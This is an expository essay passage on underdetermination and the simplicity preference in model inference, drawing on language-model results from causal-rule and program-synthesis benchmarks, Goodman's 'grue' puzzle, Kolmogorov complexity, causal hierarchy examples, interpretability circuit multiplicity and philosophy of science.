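The generator chose the positive worlds so that two to four of its prepared wrong formulas would still fit all of them. It then built negative worlds to eliminate some of those formulas. But a negative world rules out a formula only if the formula reproduces every label in that world, so it does not rule out most other wrong formulas.

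In one problem with an 18-node reference, GPT-5.2 answered "has Q or an R-arrow to something" and Grok 4 answered "has P or an R-arrow to something". Both answers passed and both have eight nodes, so we can't choose between them by size.

For 167 of the contrastive problems, Batzoglou could compare the shortest passing formula with the longest. The shortest did better on 8 percent and worse on 2 percent. On the rest they tied, usually because both failed. The coin-toss calculation assumes that nobody chose the rows to suit particular formulas, but the generator for these problems was designed to choose rows that some wrong formulas would still fit.

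### Three ReplaySCM answers

Batzoglou also describes three answers to ReplaySCM problems that fit the training data exactly. In these problems, the causal order is given. Each model size below is the total size of all the model's rules.

| Answer | Its size | Size of the true model | Withheld worlds exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, short | 18 | 28 | 7 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4, long | 95 | 23 | 3 of 8 |
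| Grok 4, long | 100 | 39 | 8 of 8 |

The short answer went wrong on X2. The true rule was

`(xor X1 X4 (and X4 (xor X1 X4 X7)))`

where `xor` with three inputs outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. This amounts to a switch: X2 copies X7 when X4 is 1 and copies X1 when X4 is 0. GPT-5.4 wrote `(or X6 X7)`. Because that fits the training data, X6 must have been 0 in every scored training row with X4 = 1 and X7 = 0. A withheld world then produced a row with X1 = 1, X4 = 1, X6 = 1 and X7 = 0, where the true value is 0 and GPT-5.4's formula gives 1. This is one of the short wrong formulas that ReplaySCM's generator failed to eliminate.

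In the long wrong answer, the true rule for X1 was `(xor X2 X5)` and GPT-5.4 wrote

`(or (and (not X2) X5) X6)`

The first part covers the case where X2 = 0 and X5 = 1. X6 stands in for the other case, where X2 = 1 and X5 = 0. This substitution worked on every scored training row but failed on a withheld row where X2 and X5 were both 0 and X6 was 1.

Grok 4's answer is the one with the long but correct rule for X3. Its size reflects how Grok 4 wrote the rules, so size would be a bad reason to reject the answer.

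Choosing the smaller model would therefore have been wrong in the first case and right in the second. In the third, it would have made no difference on any tested world.

The conventional search program described earlier gives broader evidence because it tried small rules first, starting with up to 8 nodes, then 10, then 12. Only about 60 percent of its models that fit every training observation also passed every withheld world, whether the causal order was hidden or disclosed. GPT-5.4's rate with the order disclosed was 56.2 percent, but the comparison isn't exact because GPT-5.4 fitted fewer problems. The program didn't always return the shortest fitting model, but its results show that small rules with a perfect fit are often wrong.

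### Short programs proposed by a language model

Searching programs in order of length quickly becomes impossible. With an alphabet of 128 characters, there are about 1.2 × 10^21 strings of just ten characters. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) replaces this search with proposals from GPT-5. In its method, LLM-PV, GPT-5 receives 100 labelled examples and writes up to five Python programs. The system runs each program on another 100 examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors, regardless of length.

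On inputs of length 100, the chosen programs scored 100 percent on 10,000 new examples in ten of thirteen tasks. These tasks included recognising palindromes and prime numbers, and computing parity, which here meant finding whether an odd number of ten unknown bits out of 100 were 1. A small neural network trained on 100,000 examples of the parity task fitted its training data perfectly but scored near chance on new inputs. Singhal and colleagues also gave GPT-5 examples of length 10 and tested its programs on inputs of up to length 100. On some tasks the programs still scored 100 percent, because their rules didn't depend on length.

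In the parity task, a rule that fits the data can be trusted because a wrong rule is very unlikely to fit by chance. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten bits out of 100. On random inputs, a wrong choice gives the right answer half the time, so the chance that at least one wrong choice fits all 100 examples is less than one in 10^16.

The class of all Python programs is far larger. For a 100-character program, Singhal and colleagues' version of the finite-class bound would require about 10,000 examples to guarantee an error rate below 5 percent. The 100 validation examples provide a better guarantee. If one of five programs gets them all right, its error rate is below about 4.5 percent at 95 percent confidence. GPT-5 is used to make it likely that a good program is among the five.

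### Goodman's objection

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a deeper problem with choosing the simplest rule. He defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before some future time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But "all emeralds are grue" predicts that emeralds first examined after t will be blue.

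"Grue" seems more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a time. Goodman replied that this depends on which words one starts with. "Bleen" applies to things examined before t if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention t to define "green".

The same reversal happens with formula size. Let A be 1 for green and 0 for blue, T be 1 for things not examined before t, and G be 1 for grue. Every observation so far has T = 0.

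| Hypothesis | Written with A and T | Written with G and T |
|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | `A` | `(xor G T)` |
| All emeralds are grue | `(xor A T)` | `G` |

Each hypothesis has one node in one language and three in the other.

Which rule is simplest also depends on the available operators. Suppose a language has only `not` and `if`, where `(if X4 X7 X1)` outputs X7 when X4 is 1 and X1 otherwise. These two operators can express every Boolean function. In this language, GPT-5.4's short wrong rule for X2 becomes `(if X6 X6 X7)`, and the true rule becomes `(if X4 X7 X1)`. Both have four nodes, so the wrong rule is no longer shorter, even though the data and the two functions are the same.

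### Natural predicates

One reply is that some predicates suit the world better than others. Goodman preferred "entrenched" predicates, which people have often used in successful predictions. W. V. Quine, in *Natural Kinds* (1969), connected the preference to a sense of similarity that natural selection has shaped. David Lewis, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), held that some properties are objectively more natural than others.

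The right vocabulary helps, as timers did in the reconstruction of industrial controllers. LLM-PV's results also suggest that GPT-5 favours familiar ideas and not just short programs. It scored 100 percent on recognising primes but 80.6 percent when the label depended on whether the number plus 47 was prime, a change that adds only a few characters to the program. It scored 50.1 percent, no better than guessing, when the label was a parity computed from SHA-256, a standard scrambling function. Python's standard library includes SHA-256, so a short program for that task exists too.

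But a natural vocabulary doesn't guarantee that the simpler rule is right. ReplaySCM's generator writes the true rules in the same language used to measure their size. The rule `(or X6 X7)` contains nothing like "grue", yet it was shorter than the true rule and wrong.

Interventions can sometimes show which variables are natural. If A and T are separate causes, setting T changes G and leaves A unchanged. If G and T are the separate causes, setting T changes A instead. This test doesn't solve Goodman's original puzzle, because nobody can examine an emerald after t until t arrives.

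### The invariance theorem

Another reply comes from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed in the 1960s. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x in a programming language U. If U and V are both universal, meaning that each can express any computation, then there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| ≤ c

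Putting an interpreter for V in front of a program written in V lets it run in U. The interpreter has a fixed length, so for large enough x the choice of language changes the total length by only a small proportion.

For small datasets, the constant can determine which fitting program is shortest. The 200 labels in an LLM-PV task contain at most 200 bits, which is about 25 characters of text. An interpreter for a practical programming language is far longer, so the order of the fitting programs by length could reverse between two languages without contradicting the theorem. The rules in ReplaySCM, which have 3 to 14 nodes, are even smaller.

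The theorem also doesn't apply to Boolean formulas, because a formula can't define an operation once and reuse it. A formula for the parity of ten bits takes 19 nodes if it can use a two-input `xor`. V. M. Khrapchenko proved in 1971 that a formula with only `and`, `or` and `not` must contain at least 100 variables, counting repeats. For n bits, the size of the `xor` formula grows in proportion to n and the size of the other grows at least as fast as n², so no constant bounds the difference.

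### Convergence with few changes of mind

Kevin Kelly argues in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity* (2007) that preferring simpler theories leads to the truth with the fewest changes of mind in the worst case. Kelly doesn't claim that simpler theories are more likely to be true.

For example, when a rule is noiseless, the smallest number of parents that can fit the data never falls as rows accumulate, so a researcher who always assumes this minimum only ever revises it upwards. A researcher who guesses higher may have to lower the guess when no further parent shows up, then raise it again if one appears later.

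This policy would have favoured GPT-5.4's short but wrong answer, `(or X6 X7)`, because it has two parents and the true rule has three. The withheld row would then have forced a change. That is consistent with Kelly's argument, which is that revisions will be few, not that the model will be correct at any given moment. The argument is therefore little help to someone about to rely on the model's next prediction.

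The number of parents in a model also depends on the choice of variables. "All emeralds are grue" uses one variable in a language where "grue" is a basic term, but two, color and time, in a language that has "green" and "blue" instead. Kelly tries to avoid this by defining simplicity by how later observations could overturn an answer, regardless of the language used to describe it. That definition still depends on which possibilities the researcher takes seriously.

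Convergence also requires an observation that eventually rules out the wrong model. In the earlier example where X2 copies X1, the rules Y = X1 and Y = X2 each have one parent and one node. A researcher who picks the wrong rule and only watches the system will never have a reason to change it.

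## What passing held-out tests leaves unsettled

An experiment that sets X2 would distinguish the rules Y = X1 and Y = X2, just as a row at 0000 exposed GPT-5.4's rule for X5. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies models that fit the same past observations but differ under intervention, and measures how far an experimenter must depart from the observed conditions to tell them apart.

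Other rivals pass every test of a given kind that the model passes, so running more of those tests can't rule them out. For example, no combination of the available stimuli and drugs could distinguish between the sixteen best-fitting liver-cell models.

### Two models that agree in every trial

Suppose a doctor can give a drug (X = 1) or withhold it (X = 0), and the patient either recovers (Y = 1) or doesn't (Y = 0). U is a background factor that nobody can measure. Like a fair coin, it is 0 for half of patients and 1 for the other half. Here are two models of recovery:

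- Model A: Y = U
- Model B: Y = X xor U

| | Model A, no drug | Model A, drug | Model B, no drug | Model B, drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| U = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In model A the drug does nothing. In model B it changes the outcome for every patient, curing those with U = 0 and preventing those with U = 1 from recovering. Yet both models predict a 50% recovery rate with or without the drug, so a randomised trial can't distinguish them, however large it is.

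The models differ about what would have happened to a particular patient under the other treatment. This is a counterfactual question. Take a patient who recovered without the drug, so X = 0 and Y = 1. To find out what the drug would have done:

1. Work out U from what happened. Both models give U = 1.
2. Change X to 1 and keep U the same.
3. Compute Y again. Model A gives 1 and model B gives 1 xor 1 = 0.

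Under model A the patient would have recovered anyway, and under model B the drug would have prevented it. The two models give opposite answers for every patient.

Treating the same patient twice, once with the drug and once without, can distinguish model A from model B only if U stays the same. If U is a gene, the two outcomes always match under A and always differ under B. If U changes at random between treatments, the outcomes differ half the time under both models.

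### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, sort causal questions into three layers: what an observer sees, what happens after an intervention, and what would have happened in the same case if something had been different. According to their causal hierarchy theorem, for almost all structural causal models, complete data from one layer don't determine all the answers at the layers above. "Almost all" here means that the exceptions have measure zero, much as a number picked at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly 1/2.

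Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the layers with a drug that raises the survival rate of patients who have a natural resistance to a disease and lowers it for everyone else. Doctors prescribe it for a symptom that only resistant patients have. Of the patients who take the drug, 74 percent survive, compared with 32 percent of those who don't. But if everyone took it, only 25 percent would survive, compared with 40 percent if nobody did. Judging from the records alone, giving everyone the drug would seem to be the right policy, and a trial would correct that mistake.

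A trial can still only limit, not settle, how many of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug. If everyone took the drug, 25 percent of all patients would survive. In the records, 21.5 percent of all patients took it and survived, so another 3.5 percent went untreated but would have survived with it. Untreated patients who died make up 48.3 percent of all patients. The drug would have saved at most 7.2 percent of them, which assumes that the whole 3.5 percent died. It might have saved none of them, because the 3.5 percent could all be patients who survived without it.

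Under the full model, the answer is 2.2 percent. Data on treatment and survival alone can't narrow the range beyond 0 to 7.2 percent, but recording the symptom as well would narrow it to between 1.5 and 3.8 percent. Measuring another variable can therefore reduce underdetermination without eliminating it.

ReplaySCM's systems are exceptions to the theorem. Their rules have no hidden background factor, and the tables record the root values, so "the same case" means the same root values. A model whose rules are right on every configuration also answers every counterfactual question correctly.

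### Different programs that pass the same tests

Noise and hidden variables leave more room for rivals, even when the tests are demanding. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *UNSATZ*, had nine language models experiment on 80 simulated systems and write programs to describe them, then tested the programs on unfamiliar conditions, new interventions and longer runs. Of the final programs, 230 passed:

| Compared with the true program | Passing programs |
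|---|---|
| Same terms | 6 |
| Different terms, same dependencies between variables | 171 |
| Different dependencies, same number of hidden variables | 28 |
| Different number of hidden variables | 25 |

Of the 230 passing programs, 224 had different terms from the true program. Some of these differences may be only notational, like those in Grok 4's long rule for X3. But 105 of the passing programs lacked a function that the true program uses, such as a logarithm or a sine, and could not express it exactly by other means.

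These 224 programs may not behave exactly like the true ones. For systems without randomness, a program passes if its average error in each group of tests is less than a tenth of the system's variation. More precise tests would probably distinguish many of them from the true programs.

One example is a simulated ecology with two populations and two hidden resources. In the true system, each population feeds on one resource and depletes the other. OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra wrote a program that passed with an error of 0.091, under the limit of 0.1, but in that program both populations deplete both resources. Someone using it would wrongly conclude that a growing population uses up its own food.

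Passing was still evidence of the right structure. Programs with the true dependencies passed 47 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for the rest.

### Several explanations of one neural network

In the ecology example, recording the hidden resources would help to tell the rival models apart. But seeing every part of a system may not be enough to settle how it works. Méloux and colleagues had complete access to their small XOR network and still found roughly 45,000 explanations of how it computes a four-row truth table.

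They chose small networks and Boolean functions so that they could list every candidate. Among the networks they tried, larger ones had more explanations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a case small enough to check by hand. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input X, and the output is `(or A B)`. To test an explanation, an investigator holds every part that it leaves out at 0. "Only A matters" passes, because the output still equals X when B is 0. "Only B matters" and "both matter" pass too. Setting A or B to 1 while X is 0 separates them:

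| | Normal output | Output with A set to 1 | Output with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real system | X | 1 | 1 |
| Only A matters | X | 1 | 0 |
| Only B matters | X | 0 | 1 |
| Both matter | X | 1 | 1 |

Choosing the smallest explanation would discard the correct one and leave a tie between the other two. The interventions on A and B break the tie, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will work.

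Language models show similar redundancy. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question asking only for the first step ("which country?"). This usually changed the model's preferred answer from the capital to the country.

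Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. For some of the questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. This was true of 3 of 10 such questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Showing that one group of neurons changes the answer therefore doesn't show that only that group can. Yavuz identified these subsets from the scores of the two possible answers and did not check the text the models would generate.

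Researchers have since accepted that explanations may not be unique, but they disagree about how much the differences matter. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits, or working sub-networks, from five language models given the task of copying part of a sequence. Circuits found with common words differed in structure from those found with rare words, but each worked about as well on the other's inputs. In every model but the smallest, the connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

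Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small networks that used different parts for two different rules. Their method detected the difference, which makes it less likely that they missed one in the copying task. Their result weakens the inference that many circuits mean many mechanisms, at least for that task. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so researchers have to check each case.

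### Using brain recordings to separate models

Psychologists who model choices face the same problem, and they can't list every part of a brain. In *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues warn that automated searches can produce different programs whose behaviour is indistinguishable. They propose requiring a model to predict brain activity as well as choices.

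Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two options. One model keeps a value for each option. After every choice, both values shrink by a tenth, and the chosen option gains a tenth of the reward. The person's choice depends only on the difference between the values. A second model stores just that difference, shrinks it by a tenth each time, and adds or subtracts a tenth of the reward depending on the choice. The two models always predict the same choice probabilities.

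Brain recordings might distinguish the two models. If the rewards for both options increase, both values in the first model rise, but the difference between them can stay near zero. A brain signal that followed each value separately would favour the first model.

This is a proposal, not an experimental result, and a matching signal can mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test in which simple classifiers used the internal activity of BERT, a language model, to predict whether film reviews were positive. They did better than chance at every layer, but not significantly better than classifiers that used activity from versions of BERT with random weights. Finding information about a value in a system's activity therefore doesn't prove that the system computes or uses that value. Changing the signal and checking the effect would be a stronger test.

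### Underdetermination in philosophy

Philosophers use the term underdetermination when evidence doesn't settle which theory is true. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), Pierre Duhem argued that physicists can't test a hypothesis by itself, because a prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and conditions. A failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or an assumption is wrong, but not which. If a gene network model mispredicts an experiment, for example, the cause could be a wrong rule, a badly chosen on/off threshold or a drug that didn't block its target.

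W. V. Quine extended the point to knowledge as a whole in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), where he argued that people can keep any statement, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs. In *On Empirically Equivalent Systems of the World* (1975), he examined the stronger idea that incompatible theories might fit all possible observations. He excluded pairs that become the same theory when their terms are redefined, because those differ only in wording.

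Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) suggests a response to such ties. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things is true, and van Fraassen holds that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate. In one of van Fraassen's examples, Newton's theory predicts the same observable motions whether the solar system is at rest in absolute space or moving through it at a constant velocity, so a physicist can use the theory without believing either.

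Empirical adequacy is much more demanding than passing held-out tests, because it covers every observable event that ever happens, including those nobody records. GPT-5.4's rule for X5 fails this standard if 0000 ever occurs in a row where the rule is in use.

Scientific realists want more from a theory than empirical adequacy. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least approximately true. Many realists add that a theory's explanatory power counts in its favour. Van Fraassen replies that the best available explanation may still be false, because the true one may not be among those considered.

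ReplaySCM allows a small test of Putnam's argument, because the true rules are known. When the causal order was hidden, 31 percent of the GPT-5.4 answers that fit all the training data had every rule right. Among those that also passed all the withheld worlds, the share was 66 percent, so passing was good evidence that the rules were right but did not prove it.

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin challenge the idea of a permanent tie in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991). New instruments change what scientists can observe, and new background theories change what each rival predicts. In the drug example, if U could be measured, one patient who has U = 1 and takes the drug would be enough to tell models A and B apart. Even the tie over absolute space once seemed possible to break. If light travels at a fixed speed through a medium at rest in absolute space, optical measurements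 should reveal the Earth's motion through that medium. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for such an effect in 1887 and didn't find it.

Laudan and Leplin also argue that evidence can support a theory indirectly. If chemists showed that the drug passes through the body without reacting with anything, that finding would favour model A, even though both models fit the trial data equally well.

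André Kukla replied to Laudan and Leplin in 1993 that new rivals can always replace the old ones, since anyone can invent a theory that matches the current one on all the evidence and differs elsewhere. Their argument is more persuasive for ties between two specific models, which a new measurement can often break. The argument doesn't show that only one model will remain.

### When equal behaviour is enough

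A model with the wrong structure can be as useful as the true one for prediction under the conditions already tested, and for some decisions. For example, a hospital that must either give the drug to everyone or withhold it from everyone doesn't need to choose between models A and B, because half the patients recover under either policy.

The choice between the models matters if the hospital could develop a test for U. Under model B, treating only patients with U = 0 would raise the recovery rate from 50 to 100 percent, but under model A the test would be useless. The choice also matters to a court deciding whether a particular patient failed to recover because the drug was withheld. The answer is yes under model B and no under model A.

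Repairing a system requires knowing its parts. In the system whose output is `(or A B)`, an engineer who believes that only A matters would try to stop the output by disabling A, but the output would continue unchanged because B also carries the signal.

There is more dispute about what an explanation requires. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the same motion in different terms. Few people would say that only one of them explains it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) similarly questions whether a neural network has one true division into parts, since different divisions may suit different purposes. These arguments support having several compatible descriptions, but "only A matters" is still not a good explanation when B matters too.

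A model can also be useful in a new system that shares part of its mechanism. Ji and colleagues gave AI agents a second system that shared one mechanism with the first. In six studies, an agent's program for the first system had passed. Agents that started from that program produced a passing program for the second system in five of the six, compared with two for agents that started without one. If those programs differed from the true ones as often as the 230 did, an exact copy of the mechanism wasn't necessary, although six studies are too few to be confident. Where the first program had failed, starting from it led to a passing program for the second system in only 1 of 29 studies, compared with 7 of 30 when agents started from the true program.
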